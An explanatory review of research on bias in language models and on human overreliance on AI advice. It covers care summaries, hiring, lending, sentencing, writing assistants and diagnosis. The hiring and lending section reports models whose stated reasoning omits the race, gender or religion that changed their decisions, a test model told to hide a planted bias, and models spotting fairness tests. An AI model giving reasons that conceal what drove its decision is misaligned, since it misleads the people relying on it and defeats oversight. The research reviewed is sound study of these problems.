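| BART | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |
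| Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

Only Gemma's gender gaps were statistically significant. It used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some differences in individual words, such as BART's use of "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men.

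Gemma also described disability more directly in men. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Its summaries of women's records more often began by describing the document ("The text describes…") and presented the woman as managing "despite" her condition. The language about men was more negative overall. That would look like bias against men in a job reference, but a bleak description in a care record may help someone get support.

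To check whether the models had invented the extra detail about men, Rickman searched for 54 medical terms in the summaries and the original notes. Across all four models, he found only 18 cases in which a summary contained a term missing from its source. Gemma's slant came mostly from leaving out or softening women's conditions.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later commentary, concludes that the bias reflects one model's training choices and that choosing a model is therefore a clinical decision. Llama 3's result supports this, although Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. The commentary misdescribes the study when it reports that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Rickman found that Gemma used mental-health terms more often for men.

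### Why a reader with one file cannot see the slant

One of Rickman's pairs concerns an 84-year-old. In paraphrase, Gemma described the same person like this:

| As Mr Smith | As Mrs Smith |
|---|---|
| He lives alone, has a complex medical history and poor mobility, and receives no care package. | She lives alone and, despite her limitations, is independent and keeps up her personal care. |

Either description would look normal in a file. A manager would probably see an unmet need after reading only the first, and someone coping after reading only the second. Both can be true of the same person, so checking each statement against the notes would not reveal the bias.

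Comparing summaries across a whole caseload would not help much either. Real men and women differ in their health, so a difference between their summaries may be accurate. The average gap is also small. Across the 3,702 summaries Gemma wrote for each gender, physical-health words averaged about 4.1 per summary for men and 3.9 for women. "Complex" appeared about once in every 22 summaries for men and every 35 for women.

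A small difference in emphasis can matter when a case is close to a cut-off. Suppose a manager has one assessment visit left this week and two clients with similar needs. The manager may well choose the client described as having poor mobility and no care package over the one described as independent despite her limitations. Most decisions would stay the same because the need is clearly high or low, but women would lose out more often than men in close cases.

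Rickman did not measure care decisions or test whether social workers would notice or resist the slant. A visit in person might correct a misleading summary, although he doubts that it would do so completely. The notes he tested all came from one authority and were short, partly because his secure computers could not handle longer ones. The two newer models were small versions that are now old. In a statement published by LSE, he stressed that he had found the problem in one model, and he called for rigorous testing of all models. He also selected the pair about the 84-year-old as an example, so it does not show how often such a large difference occurs.

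Larger models also have this problem. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, researchers swapped the gender in 50 real patients' notes and found that the accuracy of GPT-4o's diagnoses differed significantly.

### When the stated reasons omit the factor that mattered

A manager might ask the model to explain its conclusion and check the explanation for signs of bias. Many models can write out a chain of thought, meaning step-by-step reasoning before the answer, but experiments on hiring suggest that this reasoning often doesn't reveal bias.

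Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide which applicants for IT jobs should get an interview. They used real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. With little other context, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture or a limit on the number of interviews, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps remained after the researchers removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

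In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never acknowledged either as a factor. In one pair that Karvonen and Marks print, both candidates have the same long career in government IT. The model called the Black woman's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but it counted the white man's government and military background against him and recommended rejection. As with the care summaries, each explanation is believable unless it is compared with the other.

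Some of the 63 changes may have been random, but the researchers had evidence that the models were using race and gender. In open models, whose internal values anyone can inspect, they found the patterns that distinguish men from women and one racial group from another, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint. This usually cut the gaps to under one point, and always to under 2.5. A council or law firm that rents a closed model can't make this change itself.

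Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice. For each task, an AI model read 30 sample files and proposed factors that might affect the decision. Software then produced two versions of each file, one that emphasised the factor and one that played it down or removed it. Seven models judged up to 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The size of an effect was:

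effect = (files accepted only with the factor − files accepted only without it) ÷ all files tested

Subtracting cancels out changes that go equally in both directions, as random changes should. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as an "unverbalized bias" if its effect was statistically significant and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, a net difference of about 92 loans in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender. Most hiring effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points.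 The search also found factors that nobody had proposed by hand, including formal writing in loan applications.

Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception, with one race-related factor appearing in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as cited even when the answer dismissed it as irrelevant, so Grok may still have been biased by factors that appeared in its answers. Readers can't safely conclude that a factor had no effect just because an answer omits it or describes it as ignored.

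To check their method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants and to hide this in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. However, it can't determine whether a factor is unfair, as good English, for example, might be relevant to some decisions. The edited files may also have differed in more than the intended factor, although a filter removed 42% of the proposed factors to reduce this risk.

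These hiring models mostly favoured women, while Gemma's summaries understated women's needs. An auditor checking only for harm to women would have missed the gaps in hiring.

### Audits of sentencing and legal advice

Earlier audits of AI advice found a different pattern. In Haim, Salinas and Nyarko's *What's in a Name?* (2024), models gave less favourable advice about people with names associated with women and racial minorities, and the least favourable about people with names associated with Black women.

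*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on judicial tasks. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. The models had to propose a prison sentence for each of the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts. The researchers tested 96 such changes per model, and at a 10% significance level, about ten should look significant by chance alone. Of the 15 models in the main test, 14 had significantly more than that.

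The models' biases tended to match those that researchers have found in human judges. When gender affected the sentence, models were generally more lenient to women, and when household registration did, they were harsher to people registered in rural areas. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also showed more bias, perhaps because they had learned from biased judgments. None was accurate enough to use, since their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and do not reason before answering, but one reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do significantly better.

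People without a lawyer may ask a chatbot what a court is likely to decide. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should divide the children's time. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the other. One parent also had a serious problem, such as alcohol abuse. These are the average shares of time that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that parent in two of the nine situations:

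| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Moving the children away without consent | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |

The neutral version is essential because Eve and Parent 2 had always taken the parental leave and earned less. For the move, the gap was about 31 points even without names, so most of it probably came from the facts of the case. For violence, there was almost no gap until names were added.

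Even that result needs checking, because giving a violent mother two thirds of the time is so odd that the model may sometimes have reported the other parent's share by mistake. Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the full answers, so their stored results don't show whether this happened. They call the findings preliminary and ran no significance tests. Averaged over all nine problems, Eve's share was nearly 18 points above Adam's with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 3 points with Llama 3.3.

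### Objections to counterfactual audits

Many audits use short, artificial prompts, so their results may not apply to real work. Rickman used real notes, which largely avoids this problem. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, realistic detail increased the bias, so artificial prompts can also make a model look fairer than it is.

Results can also depend on how the prompt signals who someone is. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) created 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. In one, the user asked whether an employer who does not pay overtime is breaking the law, a question whose answer does not depend on the user's race. The researchers signalled race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. With names, Black and white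 users got nearly the same answers on average. But in legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users were more likely to get a favourable answer with some signals and less likely with others. An audit that used only names could miss that a model treats people differently because of how they write.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, acknowledges that a name can suggest social class as well as race. This is less of a problem for Rickman's study, because titles and pronouns indicate a person's gender directly.

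Newer models may also be less biased. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correcting for the number of tests. A candidate's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as any demographic difference. When a model was shown identical applications under different names, it ranked them all equally, and it could usually identify the request as a fairness test.

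The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed stronger and weaker applications to make the test harder to recognise, and still found no significant bias. To check their method, they planted artificial disparities in some results. The method reliably found the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute. Their prompts were short, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias with short prompts, so the result doesn't establish that the newer models would stay fair with a company's full instructions. Ratings and rankings also wouldn't reveal slanted wording in a summary.

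A model that shows no gender bias on one task may still show it on another. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet showed no gender disparities in the insurance audit, although it had favoured women in the hiring tests. GPT-4o did show disparities in the audit, and the group it favoured changed when the researchers removed the claimant's name.

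Random variation is harder to rule out. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which a clinical AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs of the same prompt. So if changing a patient's gender alters 8% of decisions, that alone is not evidence of bias. Rickman's summaries also varied between runs, but random variation should not consistently favour one gender across thousands of summaries. When he repeated the test on about 400 artificial notes, he found the same pattern in Gemma and none in Llama 3.

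Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on patients of four races and both sexes. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and one of the two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. The share of responses giving the same white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Young and Matthews recommend that auditors use several names for each group, measure how often a model changes its answer when nothing else has changed, and test the exact configuration that professionals will use.

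## Whether people notice and resist a biased suggestion

Rickman measured the slant in summaries of care records but did not test whether social workers would resist it. Other researchers have tested for such resistance in hiring, where people decide whether to follow an AI's recommendation, and in writing, where they receive suggestions while composing an argument. In both, people had the final say but still moved towards the AI's bias.

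### A hiring experiment with racially biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to choose applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each task showed five male candidates. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Candidates' names and memberships, such as in a Black student association, signalled their race. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

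Participants did the first task without AI. The other three tasks came with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred white candidates. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. After the researchers removed tasks in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, and others affected by an error in the recommendations, 1,526 remained. These are the estimates for the eight high-status jobs:

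| Recommendations | AI favours white candidates | Participants favour white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

On their own, participants favoured neither group. With moderate bias, they matched the AI almost exactly, and with severe bias they held back a little. If skew means the distance from an even 50%, their resistance can be expressed as:

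share of bias removed = 1 − (skew in people's choices ÷ skew in the recommendations)

For severe bias, this comes to about a fifth in high-status jobs and just under 30% in low-status ones, and for moderate bias in high-status jobs it is zero. HR Dive quotes Wilson as saying that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious", but they also accepted most of the obvious bias.

Participants followed recommendations that reversed American stereotypes about as readily as ones that matched them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports a similar result for gender, where simulated AI bias either strengthened or reversed people's stereotypes.

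The experiment's design made the AI's recommendations easy to follow. Participants had four equally good candidates and had to favour one group, so a recommendation could break the tie. The experiment therefore shows that a biased tool can determine the outcome of close cases, which is where a slanted care summary would matter most. It doesn't show that people would turn down a clearly better applicant on the tool's advice. Each participant saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations, so nobody had a chance to spot a pattern across many files.

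Having a low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. For high-status jobs, when the AI was severely biased against white candidates, participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by an average of only 4 points when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49 points when it reversed them. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the AI only after using it.

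Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures for high and low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. According to the study's summary, taking the test first can raise the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. The evidence for this is weak because, although the order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the status of the job, none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect also covered tasks without biased recommendations, so the test may have made people think about stereotypes in general without making them any better at checking the AI.

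### Writing assistants that favour one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. About half of them got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and the rest got one instructed to argue that it is bad.

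A survey then asked whether social media was good for society, though not straight after the writing, so that the purpose was harder to guess. Among people who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media. Each assistant moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. The effect on the posts was larger, as people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side. Convenience explains part of this, because the quickest writers were the most affected. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also leaned towards the assistant's view, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

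Few people noticed the slant. Among people whose views matched the assistant's suggestions, 10% disputed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views conflicted with them. The division into these groups is approximate, because the researchers asked people about their original views only afterwards, and the assistant had influenced those answers too.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, the second of which avoided that weakness. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest account in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with an AI assistant that favoured it. The attitudes of those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the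 AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Another group, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so the researchers could measure how much each person's views changed. People with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those without one did not shift. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

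Warnings did not help, says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but their attitudes shifted as far as they did without a warning. A disclaimer like ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes did not protect people either, Science News reports.

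One possible reason is that a general warning doesn't tell the writer which suggestions are slanted or how much to discount them. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each biased suggestion would work better.

### Following a recommendation and adopting a view

In the hiring experiment, the AI's recommendation was separate from the person's decision. A recruiter can see the recommendation and disagree with it, and her employer can count how often she overrules it. A writing assistant's suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence, and the writer may adopt an opinion while believing they reached it themselves. Of the people whose views the 2023 assistant opposed, only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

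Recording which suggestions people accept would miss some of this influence. In the standardised testing experiment, about 30% of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because these participants were not a random group. But people who reject every suggestion probably already disagree with the assistant more than most, which would tend to hide a shift.

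The researchers offer three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinion from it, or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily. The third explanation best fits the results for people who accepted none of the suggestions, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish between the three.

This kind of influence also makes a draft harder to review. Suppose a lawyer writes an advice memo with an assistant that leans towards settlement. When she rereads the memo for bias, she compares it with her own judgement, which the assistant may already have shifted towards settlement. A colleague who had not used the assistant would judge the memo more independently.

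### Whether the bias outlasts the tool

It is unknown how long the shifts in attitude last. Neither writing study followed up with participants, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the effect they found was probably temporary. The best evidence of persistence comes from a different task, in Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictitious disease based on which colour was more common. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 images and wrong about the ten with one particular mix of colours.

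In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten images on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The students with the AI still classified most of the images correctly, presumably because they could see the cells for themselves. The hiring participants had no such evidence that a recommendation was wrong.

In the second experiment, people diagnosed 60 images, with or without the AI, and then 25 more on their own. Those who had used the AI kept making its errors without it. The experiment doesn't show whether this habit would last for days or affect someone who already knew the job. The task was new to everyone, so those who used the AI were partly learning the task from it. A trainee who learns an area of law from a biased tool may be in a similar position.

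People can absorb an AI's bias even when they reject most of its advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer only about a third of the time. Even so, working with the AI made their judgements more biased.

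### Recruiters who partly corrected a biased tool

Working recruiters have done better in one large study. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter could look through them or go straight to her own search. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity and a lower figure means women were under-represented.

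In the vacancies where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the ratio was 0.71 for the software's top picks and 0.79 for the candidates they contacted from its list. By this measure, recruiters closed more than a quarter of the gap between 0.71 and 1. Candidates they then found through their own searches brought the overall ratio to 0.85. When recruiters ignored the suggestions, the overall ratio was 0.81.

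Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. The comparison between 0.85 and 0.81 only weakly supports this, because recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often based on the job's difficulty and sector. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is better evidence of correction, since it concerns the same vacancies. But the ratio compares candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job, so part of the remaining gap may arise because men and women work in different occupations. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

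The recruiters may have reduced the skew without noticing it. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which made deliberate balancing difficult. More likely, the recruiters read the CVs and applied criteria less skewed than the software's. Results became more equal as recruiters looked more closely, with the ratio rising from 0.65 for the suggested candidates they saw to 0.74 for those whose details they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted.

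Wilson and colleagues cite *Michael is better than Mehmet*, the study of automated hiring advice, as finding that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias in them. That fits their own experiment, in which participants slightly resisted severe bias. A reader with only a few files is unlikely to notice a moderate bias, so this effect is little help against it.

### Whether online participants can stand in for professionals

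The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment didn't answer to a company, and their choices couldn't harm real applicants. Many had some experience hiring or managing staff, but it made no detectable difference to their choices. Professionals know the job better and may have to defend their decisions, but they may also be tired and have hundreds of files to read.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a discriminatory AI that favoured men and Germans.

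These professionals followed the AI far less than the American participants had. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Yet the discriminatory AI still affected their choices, which had tended to favour women without AI but disfavoured women and Italians with it.

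The researchers had warned everyone who used the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but the experiment had no comparison group that used the same AI without a warning.

The experiment was still artificial, as the applicants were short profiles and the "job" was adding numbers. Other research also suggests that expertise does not reliably protect people against biased advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment on mental health emergencies in which such advice strongly influenced both experts and non-experts.

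None of these experiments tested lawyers. Lawyers are used to arguing positions they don't hold, which may make them less likely to adopt an assistant's opinion. They also want a brief to favour their client. The greater risk is in work that calls for neutral judgement, such as advising whether to settle or summarising the evidence for a judge. Such work often has no single right answer to check against, so it resembles choosing between equally qualified candidates more than diagnosing coloured cells.

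Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The results from Denmark suggest that a human reviewer can remove part of a tool's bias when she has time to read the files and can look beyond the tool's list. In close cases, she may pass on most of the bias, and her approval then makes the decision look independently checked. EU Policy Lab (2025), writing about the German and Italian experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

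Employers' priorities can weaken oversight further. In follow-up interviews and workshops, professionals from that experiment said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether decisions made with it had turned out right.

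## How far readers and professionals trust wrong answers

Participants in the hiring experiment chose between equally good candidates, and the writers gave opinions, so most of the AI's output could not be plainly wrong. Many professional questions do have a right answer. Researchers have tested how often people accept a wrong one by giving false or unreliable AI advice to members of the public and to doctors.

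### What readers infer from a model's text

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. Readers normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information readers get from the text. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and usually its explanation. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right.

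Besides calibration, the researchers measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. Readers were also much worse calibrated than the models, mostly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy.

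The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to asking easier questions would expect them to do better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not measurably better at telling them apart.

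A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" and more when it began "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% when readers saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences leads models to write the detailed explanations people like. Digital Health Insights describes a similar result from an MIT Media Lab study, in which people found AI answers to medical questions more thorough and easier to understand than doctors' replies, and preferred them even when they were wrong.

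Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately by keeping only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved, but participants did not answer the multiple-choice questions any better, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A lawyer could benefit more from a warning that an answer is uncertain, since she can look up the point.

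### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried seven such puzzles, and most could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

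In the main sample of the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. The first group consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group got neither money nor feedback.

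| | Right answers without AI | Right answers when the AI was right | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 20% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 42% |

The middle columns include puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot, while the last covers only those on which they did.

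The 80% rate of following wrong advice overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the tempting wrong answer by themselves. In the first experiment, participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and wrong advice raised this by about 14 points. The experiment also can't show what people were thinking, so it counts someone as having surrendered to the chatbot even if they worked through a puzzle and reached the wrong answer of 10 cents before seeing the chatbot agree.

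Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access got only about half of the puzzles right, but they rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

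Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which participants caught wrong advice. They also made participants slightly more likely to follow correct advice, so participants had become more selective, not just more suspicious. But this group also did much better than the other group without AI, and wrong advice still lowered its score by 19 points, compared with 12 in the other group. Each person did only one puzzle without AI, so this difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

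The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback may have mattered more, since it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. Lawyers have plenty of incentive to avoid sanctions but seldom get this kind of feedback, because misdescribed cases can go unnoticed.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. In all three experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

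### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

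Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

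These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors, though some physicians may have done so without reading the advice.

Both groups of physicians had AI, so the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the same comparison gives a gap of about 40 points, of which 25 came from the benefit of right answers and only 14 from the harm of wrong ones. Bad advice may likewise have harmed the physicians' diagnoses by less than the 14-point difference in their scores. The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that it did not make these doctors immune to bad advice.

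Experience seems to protect only partly against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated product that they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced ones rated 82% and 46% correctly. These figures also compare right advice with wrong advice.

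### Pathologists and a working AI model

Researchers supplied the errors in the previous experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) instead used a working image model that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without the model and then, after a two-week break, with its estimates for the same images. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

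A common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells and can miss a mutation if there are fewer. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate of the tumour cell percentage as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. They recorded automation bias when an expert was right alone but changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the model.

This happened in about 7% of the assisted estimates, or roughly 39 of 560. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

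The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many for which the model was right, so it isn't comparable with the 80% in the puzzle experiment. If the model had been on the wrong side of 25% for a fifth of the images, the experts would have switched to a wrong answer on 35% of those. But some experts might have changed their minds anyway when they saw an image again two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the study couldn't measure how many did.

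Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A common measure is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. She has rejected the AI's number but has still crossed the 25% threshold. If the true figure is 22%, she has moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one.

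Using a related statistical model, the researchers found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Moving halfway towards advice is often sensible when the advice is good and independent, but it is a mistake when the advice is bad. This anchoring was stronger under time pressure, which made the errors from automation bias larger but no more frequent. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

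Anchoring is a risk wherever a lawyer adjusts a number or a draft instead of accepting or rejecting it. If she cuts a tool's settlement estimate from £40,000 to £30,000, she may feel she has corrected it, even if she would have said £20,000 on her own.

### Law students who used AI early or late

The best recent evidence from legal work comes from a trial with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota. Four of the university's law professors ran it in autumn 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They expected students who used AI to learn an area of law to struggle once they lost access to the AI.

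The students played law firm associates working on an unfamiliar subject, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it is sold. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* gives the stages:

| Task | Time limit | Who used AI |
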